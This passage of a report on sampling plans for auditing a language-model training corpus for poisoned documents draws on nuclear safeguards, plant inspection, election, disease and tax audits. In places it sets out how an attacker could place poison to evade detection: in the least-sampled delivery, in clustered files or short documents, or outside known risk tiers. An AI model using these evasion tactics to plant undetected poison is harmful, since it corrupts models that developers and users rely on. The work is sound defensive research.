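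Inspectors therefore convert the amount of material into a number of items. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the IAEA's formula for finding items that are missing most or all of their material. The formula is the same as for poisoned documents, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number, where D is the number of items someone would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity.

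Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, and a diverter would need to empty four of them, so D is 4. For a 50% chance of selecting at least one empty container, the inspector has to check 160. If the store had 2,000 containers, the inspector would have to check 319. Either way, that is about 16% of the containers, a far larger share than the 0.28% that gives a data auditor the same chance in the reference case. But 0.28% of a billion documents is 2.8 million, so a method that works well in a storeroom takes far more work on a corpus.

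The IAEA adopted the approximation so that inspectors could use it on hand-held calculators. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation would save at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. Saving three items can be worthwhile when each measurement is expensive, but it makes no practical difference to an audit that reads millions of documents.

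Converting an amount into a number of items is less reliable than the formula. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, examined the IAEA's assumption that all items of one type contain the same mass. If some contain more than the average, a diverter who takes the fullest ones needs fewer of them. D is then smaller than the inspectors assumed, and their sample is too small. A poison count taken from an experiment can also be too high if an attacker's documents are more potent than the ones tested.

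Some nuclear checks are instead designed to detect when more than a given share of items is defective. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States verifies its stock. For its most sensitive category, the laboratory wants 95% confidence that no more than 3% of the items are defective. A sample of 99 is enough whether there are 15,000 items or 10 million. But 3% of 10 million is 300,000 items, so a check of this kind could easily fail to detect a few missing containers.

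Detection is hardest when the number of bad items is fixed and very small. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers how inspectors might look for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. If there were five warheads and inspectors checked a random tenth of the satellites, the formula gives a 41% chance that the sample would include at least one warhead. Huber puts the chance of detection at 37%, presumably because the instruments would sometimes miss a warhead. Even with perfect instruments, a 95% chance of detection would require checking about 45% of the satellites, or roughly 3,500.

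Bad items are much easier to find when there are many of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same formula to customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and then check a random sample of the recorded computation. Skipping training steps is the easiest kind of cheating to catch, because it leaves many bad entries in the record. Poisoning some of the training data leaves fewer, so uniform sampling is less likely to find it.

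### The auditor has to draw individual documents

All these calculations assume that the auditor draws individual documents at random from the whole corpus, so it makes no difference whether the poisoned documents are scattered or clustered. ISPM 31 warns that clustering makes an infestation harder to find, but comments that IPPC received on a draft of the standard point out that this isn't true when inspectors draw individual units at random. Clustering matters when inspectors instead open a few boxes and check everything inside.

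A data auditor could easily make the same mistake, because opening a few large files is simpler than fetching millions of documents from across the corpus. Suppose the reference corpus is stored in 10,000 files of 100,000 documents each, and an auditor picks 119 files at random and reads all 11.9 million documents in them. If the 250 poisoned documents are all in different files, the selection probability is about 95%, the same as if the auditor had drawn that many documents individually. If they are all in one file, it is only 1.19%, the chance of picking that file. A contributor's documents may well arrive together, so the auditor should expect clusters or ask the developers to shuffle the corpus thoroughly before dividing it into files.

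Picking random positions in the text makes long documents more likely to be sampled than short ones, because they cover more positions. The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used were about 200 tokens long, a fifth of the average in the reference corpus, so each would have only a fifth of the average document's chance of selection. If there were 250 of them, a sample of 11.9 million documents drawn this way would have about a 45% chance of including at least one, instead of 95%. To avoid this, the auditor should number the documents and draw numbers at random, so that a short web comment is as likely to be drawn as a whole book.

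## Does it help to sample each contributor or source separately?

A consortium's corpus arrives as several deliveries, so an auditor could draw a separate sample from each one instead of one sample from the merged list. This is stratified sampling, which the IPPC's standard for plant inspectors describes as dividing a shipment into parts, or strata, and drawing units from every part. In a training corpus, a stratum might be one contributor's delivery or one website.

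The auditor must also decide how to divide the sample among the strata. Proportional allocation takes the same fraction of every stratum, so a delivery with 60% of the documents gets 60% of the sample. Equal allocation takes the same number of documents from each stratum. Neyman allocation takes more from strata that are large and varied. According to CEC, an Indian producer of university courses, it makes the sample from stratum k proportional to N_k × S_k. N_k is the number of documents in the stratum, and S_k is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the documents differ in whatever the auditor is measuring. Brito, Silva and colleagues (2015) trace the method to a 1934 discussion by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

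### Neyman allocation is meant for averages

A pollster estimating a country's average income needs only a few interviews in a district where everyone earns about the same, but many in a district with both rich and poor people. Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of interviews among districts so that the estimate of the average has the smallest possible error.

An auditor looking for poison can't use this rule directly. If a share p_k of a delivery is poisoned, its standard deviation is √(p_k(1 − p_k)), but the auditor doesn't know p_k before the audit. A small pilot sample will almost certainly contain no poisoned documents, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero for every delivery and leaves nothing to base the allocation on.

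The auditor might instead base the allocation on the variability of something easier to measure, such as spam. Suppose one contributor supplied 600 million of the billion documents, and 0.1% of them are spam, while the other deliveries contain 4% spam. Neyman allocation gives the large delivery about 19% of the sample instead of 60%. If the auditor reads 11.9 million documents and that contributor planted all 250 poisoned ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 62%, compared with 95% for uniform sampling. The auditor reads less of a delivery that contains little spam, and an attacker can easily supply one. *Material-based Stratification*, a text on sampling contaminated surfaces, likewise presents allocation by variability as a way to estimate an average and covers detection separately.

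### Five contributors

Suppose five contributors delivered 600, 200, 100, 80 and 20 million documents. One of them planted all 250 poisoned documents, and the auditor doesn't know which. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, whoever the attacker is, the auditor can apply the sample-size formula to each delivery separately. With D = 250, the required sample is 1.19% of each delivery, whatever its size.

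The table compares this plan with one that reads the same number of documents from every contributor. Each percentage is the probability of selecting at least one poisoned document if all of them are in that contributor's delivery.

| Documents delivered | Equal fractions: documents read | Selection probability | Equal numbers: documents read | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 7.1 million | 95% | 2.4 million | 63% |
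| 200 million | 2.4 million | 95% | 2.4 million | 95% |
| 100 million | 1.2 million | 95% | 2.4 million | 99.8% |
| 80 million | 0.95 million | 95% | 2.4 million | 99.9% |
| 20 million | 0.24 million | 95% | 2.4 million | over 99.99% |
| Total | 11.9 million | | 11.9 million | |

Equal fractions require 11.9 million reads, the same as uniform sampling, because 1.19% of every delivery adds up to 1.19% of the corpus.

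Sampling the same number of documents from each contributor means the largest is checked much less thoroughly than the others, though it may look fairer to the members. Raising the largest contributor's selection probability to 95% would mean reading 7.1 million documents from each contributor, 35.7 million in total. That would be more than a third of everything the smallest contributor delivered.

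### Why equal fractions are the best defence

An attacker who knows the sampling plan will put the poisoned documents in the delivery with the smallest sampled fraction. Against such an attacker, no allocation does better than sampling the same fraction of every delivery.

Let f_k be the fraction of delivery k that the auditor reads. The overall sampling fraction f is the average of these fractions, weighted by delivery size, so at least one delivery has an f_k no larger than f. If the attacker puts all D poisoned documents there, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − f_k)^D, which is at least (1 − f)^D. No allocation of the sample across deliveries can therefore guarantee a chance higher than 1 − (1 − f)^D of selecting at least one poisoned document.

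Reading the same fraction of every delivery reaches this limit. Suppose the auditor reads a fraction f of each delivery, and the attacker puts D₁ poisoned documents in the first, D₂ in the second and so on. The chance of missing every poisoned document in delivery k is at most (1 − f)^(D_k). The samples are independent, so these chances multiply, and the exponents add up to D, the total number of poisoned documents. The chance of missing all of them is therefore at most (1 − f)^D, however the attacker divides them. If the auditor divides the same amount of reading unequally, at least one delivery is sampled at a fraction below f, and the attacker can put the poisoned documents there.

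*Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for plant inspections. In its example, a shipment contains one line of 20,000 units and another of 10,000, and inspectors check 600 units to detect an overall infestation of 0.5%. If they check 400 from the larger line and 200 from the smaller, the chance of detection is at least 95% wherever the infested units are. Moving five checks from either line to the other can bring that chance slightly below 95%.

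An IAEA statistics manual reaches the same conclusion for nuclear material. If inspectors set each stratum's sample to detect the loss of the full goal amount, the overall detection probability holds no matter how a diverter divides that amount among the strata. The manual also uses game theory to find the best sampling plan against a diverter who responds to that plan. In an example from a uranium fuel plant, the game-theory plan gives samples of 479 and 477 items for the two largest strata, while the ordinary formula gives 470 and 475.

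The auditor could pick one contributor at random and read much more of its text, instead of reading a little from everyone. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two parties to check. The inspector should divide the effort between them if each extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, and should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit raises it by more.

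If an auditor can recognise a single poisoned document, each extra document they read adds less to the chance of finding one. Suppose two contributors delivered 500 million documents each, only one of them supplied poisoned documents, and the auditor can read 11.9 million documents in total. Splitting the reading evenly between the contributors gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one poisoned document. Reading from only one contributor, chosen at random, gives just under 50%, because half the time the auditor picks the contributor with no poisoned documents.

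Concentrating the sample on one contributor can be better than dividing it among contributors if the auditor notices poison only when the sample contains at least two examples. With a million reads, the chance of drawing two or more is 2.6% if the auditor divides them and 4.5% if the auditor uses them all on one contributor picked at random. Both chances are too low to be of much use.

### What separate samples add

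With large deliveries, stratifying by contributor at equal fractions hardly changes the chance of finding the poison. It fixes the number of documents sampled from each contributor, but in a large audit a uniform sample gives nearly the same numbers. A uniform sample of 11.9 million would include about 238,000 documents from the smallest contributor, give or take a thousand. The difference is greater in a very small audit, where a uniform sample of 100 documents has a 13% chance of including none from that contributor.

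A more useful benefit of sampling contributors separately is that it can support a conclusion about each one. In the plant example, the 600 checks give 95% confidence only about the shipment as a whole. If 0.5% of the smaller line were infested and the larger line were clean, the 200 checks on the smaller line would have only a 63% chance of finding any infestation. Lane and colleagues therefore insist that inspectors reject the whole shipment if they find a pest in one line. The IPPC's standard calls for sampling different lines separately, which would mean 600 checks on each, but Lane and colleagues consider this unnecessarily strict.

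An auditor looking for a fixed number of poisoned documents doesn't face this choice, because a 1.19% sample of each delivery is already large enough to test that delivery on its own. The consortium can tell each member that if it had planted 250 poisoned documents, the audit had a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If all five contributors planted 50 each, the audit would have only a 45% chance of drawing one from any particular delivery, but still a 95% chance of drawing at least one overall.

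Sampling each contributor separately also lets the consortium audit only the contributors it distrusts. If it distrusts only the contributor of 20 million documents, it can read 238,000 of them for a 95% selection probability, or 365,000 for 99%. At three minutes per document, reading 238,000 would take one person about six years of full-time work, compared with about 300 years for the 11.9 million in an audit of all five contributors. But this leaves the other four contributors unchecked, so the consortium needs good reason to trust them.

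The auditor may also have good reasons besides trust to read a larger fraction of one contributor's documents than another's. Suppose the smallest delivery is a court archive that the developers will train on four times, so the auditor assumes a poison count of 63 there instead of 250. The auditor would then need to read 4.6% of the archive, or about 929,000 documents, which raises the total for all five contributors from 11.9 million to 12.6 million.

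Some deliveries may also be in languages in which the reader is more likely to miss poison. Lane and colleagues show that the fraction of documents read should rise as the chance of recognising a bad item falls. If the reader recognises only half the poisoned documents in the delivery of 80 million, the auditor should read twice as much of it, or 1.9 million documents.

Someone diverting nuclear material can sometimes lower the chance of detection by taking it from several strata instead of one. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) models an enrichment plant that stores depleted, natural and enriched uranium in separate groups of cylinders. A diverter who took everything from one group would have at least a 13.2% chance of being detected. Taking about 80% of the target amount from the enriched cylinders and the rest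 from the depleted ones lowered this to 11.2%.

Part of the explanation is that a single enriched cylinder holds slightly less than the diverter needs. A diverter who uses only that group therefore has to open a second cylinder, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. Poisoned documents are so small and numerous that an attacker would gain almost nothing from rounding of this kind. However, the inspectors' instruments also vary in accuracy from one group to another, and an attacker could exploit similar differences in the reader's ability to spot poison unless the auditor allowed for them.

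### Sampling every source

IPPC's standard says stratified sampling will "almost always improve detection accuracy" where feasible. With five large deliveries the improvement is negligible, because even in the smallest one, 250 poisoned documents are only one in 80,000. Stratifying can help much more when a stratum is so small that poison makes up a large part of it.

Suppose the billion documents come from a million sources, such as websites, journals or court archives, with an average of 1,000 documents each. The auditor reads five random documents from every source, or 5 million in total. If the attacker controls a source of 500 documents and has poisoned half of them, each document drawn from it has about a one-in-two chance of being poisoned. The chance that all five are harmless is about 3%, so the selection probability is about 97%. A uniform sample of 5 million documents has a selection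 probability of only 71%.

About two-fifths of this improvement comes from controlling how many documents the auditor reads from the source. A uniform sample misses the source entirely about 8% of the time, and often includes only one of its documents. If the auditor always read two or three documents from the source, or 0.5% of it on average, the selection probability would be 81%. The rest of the improvement comes from reading five documents, or 1% of the source, which is twice the average fraction for the corpus.

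Sampling small sources more heavily leaves fewer draws for large ones. If the 250 poisoned documents are in a source of 100,000, five draws have only a 1.2% chance of including at least one. An attacker who knows that the auditor reads five documents per source, whatever its size, will put the poisoned documents in the largest source available.

To close this gap, the auditor could read 0.5% of every source but never fewer than five documents. The selection probability would then be at least 71%, and still 97% for the half-poisoned small source. But the extra reading could bring the total close to 10 million documents, depending on how much the sources vary in size. A uniform sample of 10 million has a 92% selection probability wherever the poison is. Reading at least five documents per source is therefore better only if the consortium expects the poison to be concentrated in a small source.

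The sources also have to be large enough on average. Common Crawl's June 2026 copy of the web has only about 51 pages per host. Reading five pages from each of its 40.8 million hosts could take up to 204 million reads. An auditor could group small hosts, for example by owner or registration date, but an attacker's pages would then be a smaller share of each group.

### Reading whole sources is a mistake

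It would be easier to pick some sources at random and read everything in them. This is cluster sampling, which is often the most practical method for plant inspectors, according to the IPPC's standard. Like stratified sampling, it begins by dividing the corpus into groups, but it includes every document from some groups and none from the rest, rather than some documents from every group.

The next table gives the selection probability for three designs. In each, the auditor reads about 5 million documents from the million sources. In the design in the last column, the auditor picks 5,000 sources at random and reads every document in them.

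| Where the 250 poisoned documents are | Uniform sample | Five from every source | 5,000 whole sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one source of 500 | 71% | 97% | 0.5% |
| All in one source of 1,000 | 71% | 76% | 0.5% |
| All in one source of 100,000 | 71% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 25 in each of 10 sources of 1,000 | 71% | 72% | 4.9% |
| One in each of 250 sources of 1,000 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

As with reading whole files, the auditor has 250 nearly independent chances to find the poison if it is scattered, but only one if it is all in the same source. To have a 95% chance of picking that source, the auditor would have to read 95% of the sources. The IPPC's standard includes a formula for clustered infestations, but using it requires the degree of clustering, which inspectors generally don't know, according to the standard.

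Election auditors also prefer small units. They can check individual ballots or all the ballots from a precinct, the area served by one polling place. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains that the number of units an audit needs hardly depends on their size, so checking 200 ballots gives about as much assurance as checking 200 precincts, with far less work. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) says that smaller units reduce the total number of ballots to check, but that auditors often had to use whole precincts because the counting systems reported no smaller totals. A data auditor can avoid a similar restriction by asking early for access to individual documents.

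If opening every source is impractical, the auditor can pick a tenth of the sources at random and read 50 documents from each instead of five. The total is still about 5 million reads. If the poisoned documents are scattered over 250 sources, the selection probability is still about 71%. If they make up half of one small source, the probability falls from 97% to 10%, because the auditor has only a one-in-ten chance of opening that source.

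Attackers can also use patterns that aren't in the table, and the hardest one for an auditor to detect may lie between the extremes. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, examined how a diverter might take plutonium from a pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins. The diverter needs 384 pins and could empty four assemblies or take one pin from each of 384 assemblies. Inspectors would make 100 checks, but only 25 would use an instrument that can detect a single missing pin.

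A diverter who empties four assemblies has about a 15% chance of being detected, while one who takes a single pin from each of 384 assemblies has a chance of over 98%. The diverter's best choice is to take up to 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which lowers the chance to 13%. The second-best instrument would detect 29 missing pins in an assembly, but not 28.

The IAEA assumes that a diverter takes the same amount from every affected item, which keeps the mathematics simple. Joyce and colleagues also tried an unequal diversion in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with 4 pins missing from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of another 10. The inspection plan was designed for a 50% chance of detection under the equal-diversion assumption, and it detected this mixture about 91% of the time. This mixture didn't help the diverter, but another might. An auditor who reads five documents from every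 source similarly has to search for the hardest-to-detect way of spreading poisoned documents across sources. A uniform sample of all the documents avoids this search, because the chance of detection doesn't depend on how the poisoned documents are spread.

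## Does it help to look where the risk is highest?

An auditor who reads the same fraction of everything spends most of their effort on text that is probably harmless. In the reference case, a uniform random sample of a million documents has a 22% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. If the auditor has some idea where poison is likely to be, reading more of that text and less of the rest might raise the chance without adding work.

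In risk-weighted sampling, the auditor gives documents that seem riskier a higher chance of entering the sample. The auditor might judge risk by a document's origin, its age, how hard it is for outsiders to review, or a suspicion score from an AI model. The draw is still random. ASTM, a standards organisation, defines a probability sample as one selected by a chance process that gives every possible sample a specified probability, and these probabilities don't have to be equal.

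Let π_i be the chance that document i enters the sample. If the auditor draws documents independently of each other, the chances of missing the poisoned ones multiply:

selection probability = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_D)

Here π₁ to π_D are the sampling chances of the D poisoned documents only. If there are two, with chances of 1% and 3%, the auditor misses both with probability 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%, so the selection probability is about 4%. When all the chances are small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is their sum, which equals the average number of poisoned documents in the sample. Weighting therefore helps if and only if it gives the poisoned documents a higher average chance than uniform sampling would.

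### A risky tenth

Suppose the auditor rates 100 million of the billion documents as risky and can read a million in total. The table gives the selection probability for three ways of using those reads, depending on where the 250 poisoned documents are.

| Location of the poisoned documents | Uniform sample | All reads in the risky tenth | Half in the risky tenth, half elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
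| 200 in the risky tenth, 50 elsewhere | 22% | 87% | 64% |
| 25 in the risky tenth, 225 elsewhere | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| All 250 elsewhere | 22% | 0% | 13% |

In the top row, the risk rating is good. If all the reads go to the risky tenth, they cover 1% of it, and the chance of missing all 200 poisoned documents there is 0.99^200, or 13%. The even split, with half the reads in the risky tenth and half in the rest, covers 0.5% of the risky tenth and about 0.06% of the rest.

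In the middle row, the rating is worthless and the risky tenth contains exactly a tenth of the poison, so the auditor loses nothing by following the rating. A rating does damage only when poison is rarer in the part rated risky than elsewhere. That is unlikely to happen by chance, but an attacker who knows the rating can easily arrange it, as in the bottom row.

### A game of hiding and searching

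Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since 1953, when John von Neumann described a hide-and-seek game in which one player picks a cell in a grid of numbers and the other tries to guess its row or column. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) extends the game to many hidden items and many searchers, such as police looking for contraband in warehouses. The searching side tries to leave as few items undetected as possible on average. A data auditor instead wants the best chance of finding at least one poisoned document, because a single find is enough to raise the alarm. A plan that finds ten poisoned documents in one audit out of ten has the same average as a plan that finds one every time, but it misses the poisoning in the other nine audits.

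The attacker chooses where to put the poisoned documents, and the auditor chooses where to read. If 250 poisoned documents work equally well anywhere in the corpus, no weighting can guarantee a better chance of detection than uniform sampling, for the same reason that sampling the same fraction of each contributor's documents is the best defence.

The answer changes if an attack needs more documents in some places than in others. Let D_j be the number of poisoned documents an attack needs if it uses only stratum j, and let f_j be the fraction of that stratum the auditor reads. The chance of a miss is (1 − f_j)^(D_j). Taking the logarithm and changing its sign gives a measure of how well the audit covers the stratum:

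coverage of stratum j = −D_j ln(1 − f_j)

Higher coverage lowers the chance of a miss, so an attacker who knows the plan will choose the stratum with the lowest coverage. As long as the coverages differ, the auditor can raise the lowest one by moving some reads there from a better-covered stratum. The best plan therefore gives every stratum the same coverage, −D_j ln(1 − f_j) = c, and the selection probability is 1 − e^(−c) whichever stratum the attacker picks.

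For small fractions, −ln(1 − f_j) is almost the same as f_j, so the rule becomes:

f_j ≈ c / D_j

The auditor should read a fraction f_j of stratum j that is inversely proportional to D_j, the number of documents an attack needs there, so f_j is about c/D_j for some constant c. If stratum j contains N_j documents, the total number of reads is about c times the sum of N_j/D_j, so the total amount of reading determines c. When D_j is the same in every stratum, so is f_j, and the rule gives uniform sampling.

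Suppose the developers have an AI model rewrite 900 million of the documents before training, and that this weakens poisoned text enough that an attack there needs 1,000 documents. In the other 100 million, 250 are still enough. With a million reads, c is 1 million / (100 million/250 + 900 million/1,000), or about 0.77. The auditor reads about 308,000 of the unaltered documents and 692,000 of the rewritten ones, and the selection probability is 54% in both parts. Uniform sampling would give 63% for the rewritten text but only 22% for the rest, which the attacker would therefore target.

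Splitting the attack between the two parts doesn't help the attacker if placing half the documents needed for a full attack in each part has the same effect as a full attack in one. With 125 documents in the unaltered text and 500 in the rewritten text, the selection probability is still 54%.

Splitting can still help in some cases, as it did for the diverter when there were three groups of uranium cylinders. Bevill and colleagues suggest that inspectors could eventually shift effort among strata to make the diverter's best combination as easy to detect as possible, which is also the aim of the rule above.

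### When are weights more than a guess?

Sampling some text more heavily is sound when an attacker who knows the sampling weights would have to give something up to avoid that text. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) summarises a similar result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort into the strata where a cheater has more to gain, and that cheating will be concentrated there too. In a training corpus, the clearest disadvantage for the attacker is having to plant more documents, because the rule includes this directly through D_j.

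Lack of access is an even better reason. Suppose that nine-tenths of the corpus comes from an archive, and that someone outside the consortium recorded checksums of its files before the project began. No member can have altered those files since then. An auditor worried only about members can therefore use all million reads on the remaining tenth. If that tenth contains 250 poisoned documents, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. Relying on a document's age is sound here because the record is independent. A date printed on the document wouldn't be evidence of its age, since the supplier could have typed any date. The audit would still miss any poison that an outsider planted in the archive before the checksums were recorded.

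Other deterrents are hard to turn into a sampling fraction. A member that wanted to hide poison in another member's delivery might have to break into that member's systems or bribe its staff, and could be caught. This is a reason to read less of a well-guarded delivery, but how much less depends on how much risk the attacker will accept, which the auditor can only guess.

Many plausible risk ratings don't make an attack any harder. An auditor might rate text as high-risk because it is in a particular language, comes from a newly created website, or has an unusual style. If 250 documents in another language or a conventional style would work just as well, the attacker can write those instead. Such a rating may still help catch a careless attacker, or text that a contributor unknowingly passed on from a tampered source. But it shouldn't count towards the chance of catching a contributor that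 knows the rules.

Giving lighter checks to contributors with good records is risky, because someone planning a single attack could deliver harmless text for a year or two and then submit poisoned documents. Plant inspectors do use past behaviour to decide how much to check. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for import inspectors, covers schemes that inspect some shipments less thoroughly or skip them, and treats the reduction as an incentive. This makes sense for an exporter that wants to avoid delays and has to control pests all the time to keep its good record.

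### Secret weights and a minimum everywhere

If attackers can evade sampling weights they know, the auditor could keep the weights secret, which can work against an attacker who has no way of learning them. The best of the three plans for the risky tenth then depends on the probability that the attacker knows the rating and avoids that tenth. Below about 63%, putting all the reads there gives the best chance on average. Between 63% and 82%, the even split is best, and above 82%, uniform sampling is best. These thresholds assume that the tenth holds 200 of the 250 poisoned documents when the attacker doesn't avoid it, and an auditor will rarely have evidence for such a figure.

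Keeping the weights secret is especially hard in a consortium, because the suspects are members. They may have staff on the audit team, and can reasonably ask how the audit treats their text. They may also guess the weights, since most people would list similar sources as suspicious. Avenhaus describes a comparable problem on Munich's public transport. A newspaper reported in 1997 that ticket inspectors there brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

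An auditor who follows the equal-coverage rule can publish the weights, because an attacker who reads the whole plan will still find no stratum with a lower chance of selection. Only the selection of individual documents must stay unpredictable. In their survey *Inspection games* (2002), Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir treat an inspector's ability to announce a strategy and commit to it as a form of leadership.

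An auditor who still wants to act on a hunch can limit the damage if it is wrong by reading at least a fraction m of every part of the corpus. The selection probability is then at least 1 − (1 − m)^D, however wrong the weights are. With a million reads, the auditor could spread half evenly over the whole corpus and use the other half on the tenth rated riskiest. The selection probability would be 68% if the rating is good and 12% if the attacker avoids that tenth. The guaranteed 12% is about half the probability under uniform sampling. A larger audit gives up much less to guarantee a minimum, as surveys of animal disease illustrate.

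### Animal disease surveys

To trade livestock freely, a country may have to show that it has no cases of certain diseases. Switzerland tests cattle herds every year for two viral infections, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR) and enzootic bovine leucosis (EBL). The survey must have a 99% chance of detecting either disease if 0.2% of herds have it. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) presents a survey design with two parts. A random sample of farms alone gives a 90% chance of detection, and adding a second sample from the riskiest farms raises this to 99%.

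Fifteen experts estimated how much each of five factors, such as buying many cattle or being close to the border, raises a farm's risk of IBR. Only one of the 52,176 farms had all five.

| Disease | Random part | Targeted part | Total farms | Farms in an entirely random survey | Saving in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 1,158 | 83 | 1,241 | 2,259 | 40% |
| EBL | 1,150 | 600 | 1,750 | 2,243 | 8% |

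The saving is smaller for EBL because its three risk factors are weaker and the high-risk farms tend to have larger herds, so each farm requires more blood samples. If the experts were completely wrong, the random part would still give a 90% chance of detection.

Blickenstorfer and colleagues could check the ratings against only a few real cases. All three farms in a 2009 outbreak of IBR had at least one risk factor. About 60% of Swiss farms do, so three farms picked at random would all have one about one time in five. One of the three had four factors, which is rare, so it is somewhat better evidence for the ratings.

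The same design suits a large audit of training data. Reading 9.2 million documents at random from the reference corpus gives a 90% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents. If 200 of them are in the risky tenth, another 1.1 million reads there raise the chance to 99%. That makes 10.3 million reads in total, while a uniform sample would need 18.3 million to reach 99%. A uniform sample of 10.3 million would give a 92.5% chance, so targeting the extra reads adds 6.5 percentage points in this case. If the attacker has avoided the risky tenth, the chance stays at 90%, which is 2.5 points lower than with the uniform sample.

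Targeting saved even more in a study of foot-and-mouth disease in the English county of Devon. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues, 2011) used data from the 2001 epidemic to estimate each sheep farm's chance of having an undetected infection. Testing the 184 riskiest farms would give a 95% chance of finding an infected one, while a random survey would need 945 farms. Those figures assume that the model's risk estimates are correct. Targeting still did better than random selection when the researchers knew the risk for only 20% of the farms.

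Handel and colleagues warn that a very poor model could do worse than the usual random survey. This is because the usual survey draws only from farms within 10 kilometres of a known outbreak, so it already uses a simple and fairly good risk rating.

Their other result doesn't require weighting the draw. If inspectors can test 50 farms a day and choose and visit the riskiest farms first, they would reach the last infected farm in the sample after 2.8 days on average, compared with 18.4 days for a random survey in random order. A data auditor could draw a uniform sample and read its riskiest documents first. Each document's chance of selection would not change, and if the risk rating is any good, the auditor would tend to find any poisoned documents in the sample sooner.

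Earlier surveys can also reduce the work. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* (2006) reports that repeat surveys in one application needed samples 60% to 80% smaller, mainly because few live animals had arrived from countries with more disease. Similarly, if a consortium adds 200 million documents to 800 million that it has already audited, it can read 1.19% of the new documents (2.4 million) instead of 1.19% of the whole collection (11.9 million). This works only if checksums show that the older text is unchanged and if the earlier audit read the same fraction.

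All these savings depend on a virus spreading without regard to where inspectors look. They show how much a good risk rating helps when nobody is trying to evade it, so they are weak evidence of how much it would help against a contributor who may have read the rating.

### Tax audits

Taxpayers do react to audits, so tax agencies are closer to the auditor's situation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most returns for audit because something about them suggests an error, but it also audits some at random. According to *Tax Administration*, a 2002 report from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS had last measured how well people comply using returns from 1988 and feared it was getting worse at choosing which returns to audit. It therefore planned to review 49,000 returns drawn at random from more than 129 million. A year later, GAO put the number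 at about 47,000.

Keeping weights up to date is a continuing problem. In 2024, GAO found that one IRS selection programme still used some risk scores from 2001. Another GAO report that year examined a plan to audit 8% of returns with incomes of $10 million or more. In the first two years of results, auditors recommended less additional tax per audit under this plan than in other audits of people with similar incomes. IRS officials said that the auditors were still gaining experience and had closed the simpler cases first, so the results could change. The comparison shows that extra audits of a plausible target may find less than expected, but it doesn't show that high income is a poor guide to unpaid tax.

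The random tax audits are informative because unpaid tax is common. The IRS uses them to help estimate the total shortfall, which GAO puts at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Poisoned documents are too rare for a random sample to show which risk ratings are right, so the random part of a data audit can't correct the ratings as it does for tax. It still guarantees a minimum chance of selection.

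### Drawing by the dollar

Financial auditors can weight a sample without guessing who is dishonest. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat every dollar in a ledger as an item, draw a sample of dollars, and check the account each one belongs to, so an account's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded value. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and described it in 1963.

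Suppose five accounts are worth $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100. The auditor keeps a running total of their values, picks a random starting point, and selects every 500th dollar. The $800 and $600 accounts are certain to be checked because each is larger than the $500 gap between selected dollars, while the $100 account has a one-in-five chance.

Large accounts deserve more attention because an error in them can matter more and they are more often wrong. In customer accounts from one large firm, the median error rate was 2.4% when researchers counted accounts and 4.0% when they counted dollars. For inventories, the rates were 15.4% and 18.6%. The researchers had chosen ledgers with many errors, so typical rates may be lower.

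For training data, the closest equivalent to a document's value is the number of times the developers train on it. If each repeated exposure counts as much as the first, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is inversely proportional to how often each is used, so sampling documents in proportion to their training use follows the equal-coverage rule. Suppose the developers use 100 million of the billion documents four times and the rest once. The table shows the selection probability for a million reads.

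| Part of the corpus | Poisoned documents needed | Uniform sample | Drawn by training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents used four times | 63 | 6% | 18% |
| 900 million documents used once | 250 | 22% | 18% |

For a 95% chance of detection in both parts, the auditor would have to read about 15.4 million documents drawn this way, compared with 46.4 million in a uniform sample. Unlike a rating based on suspicion, this one is hard to exploit, because an attacker who moves to less-used text to avoid the auditor has to plant four times as many documents.

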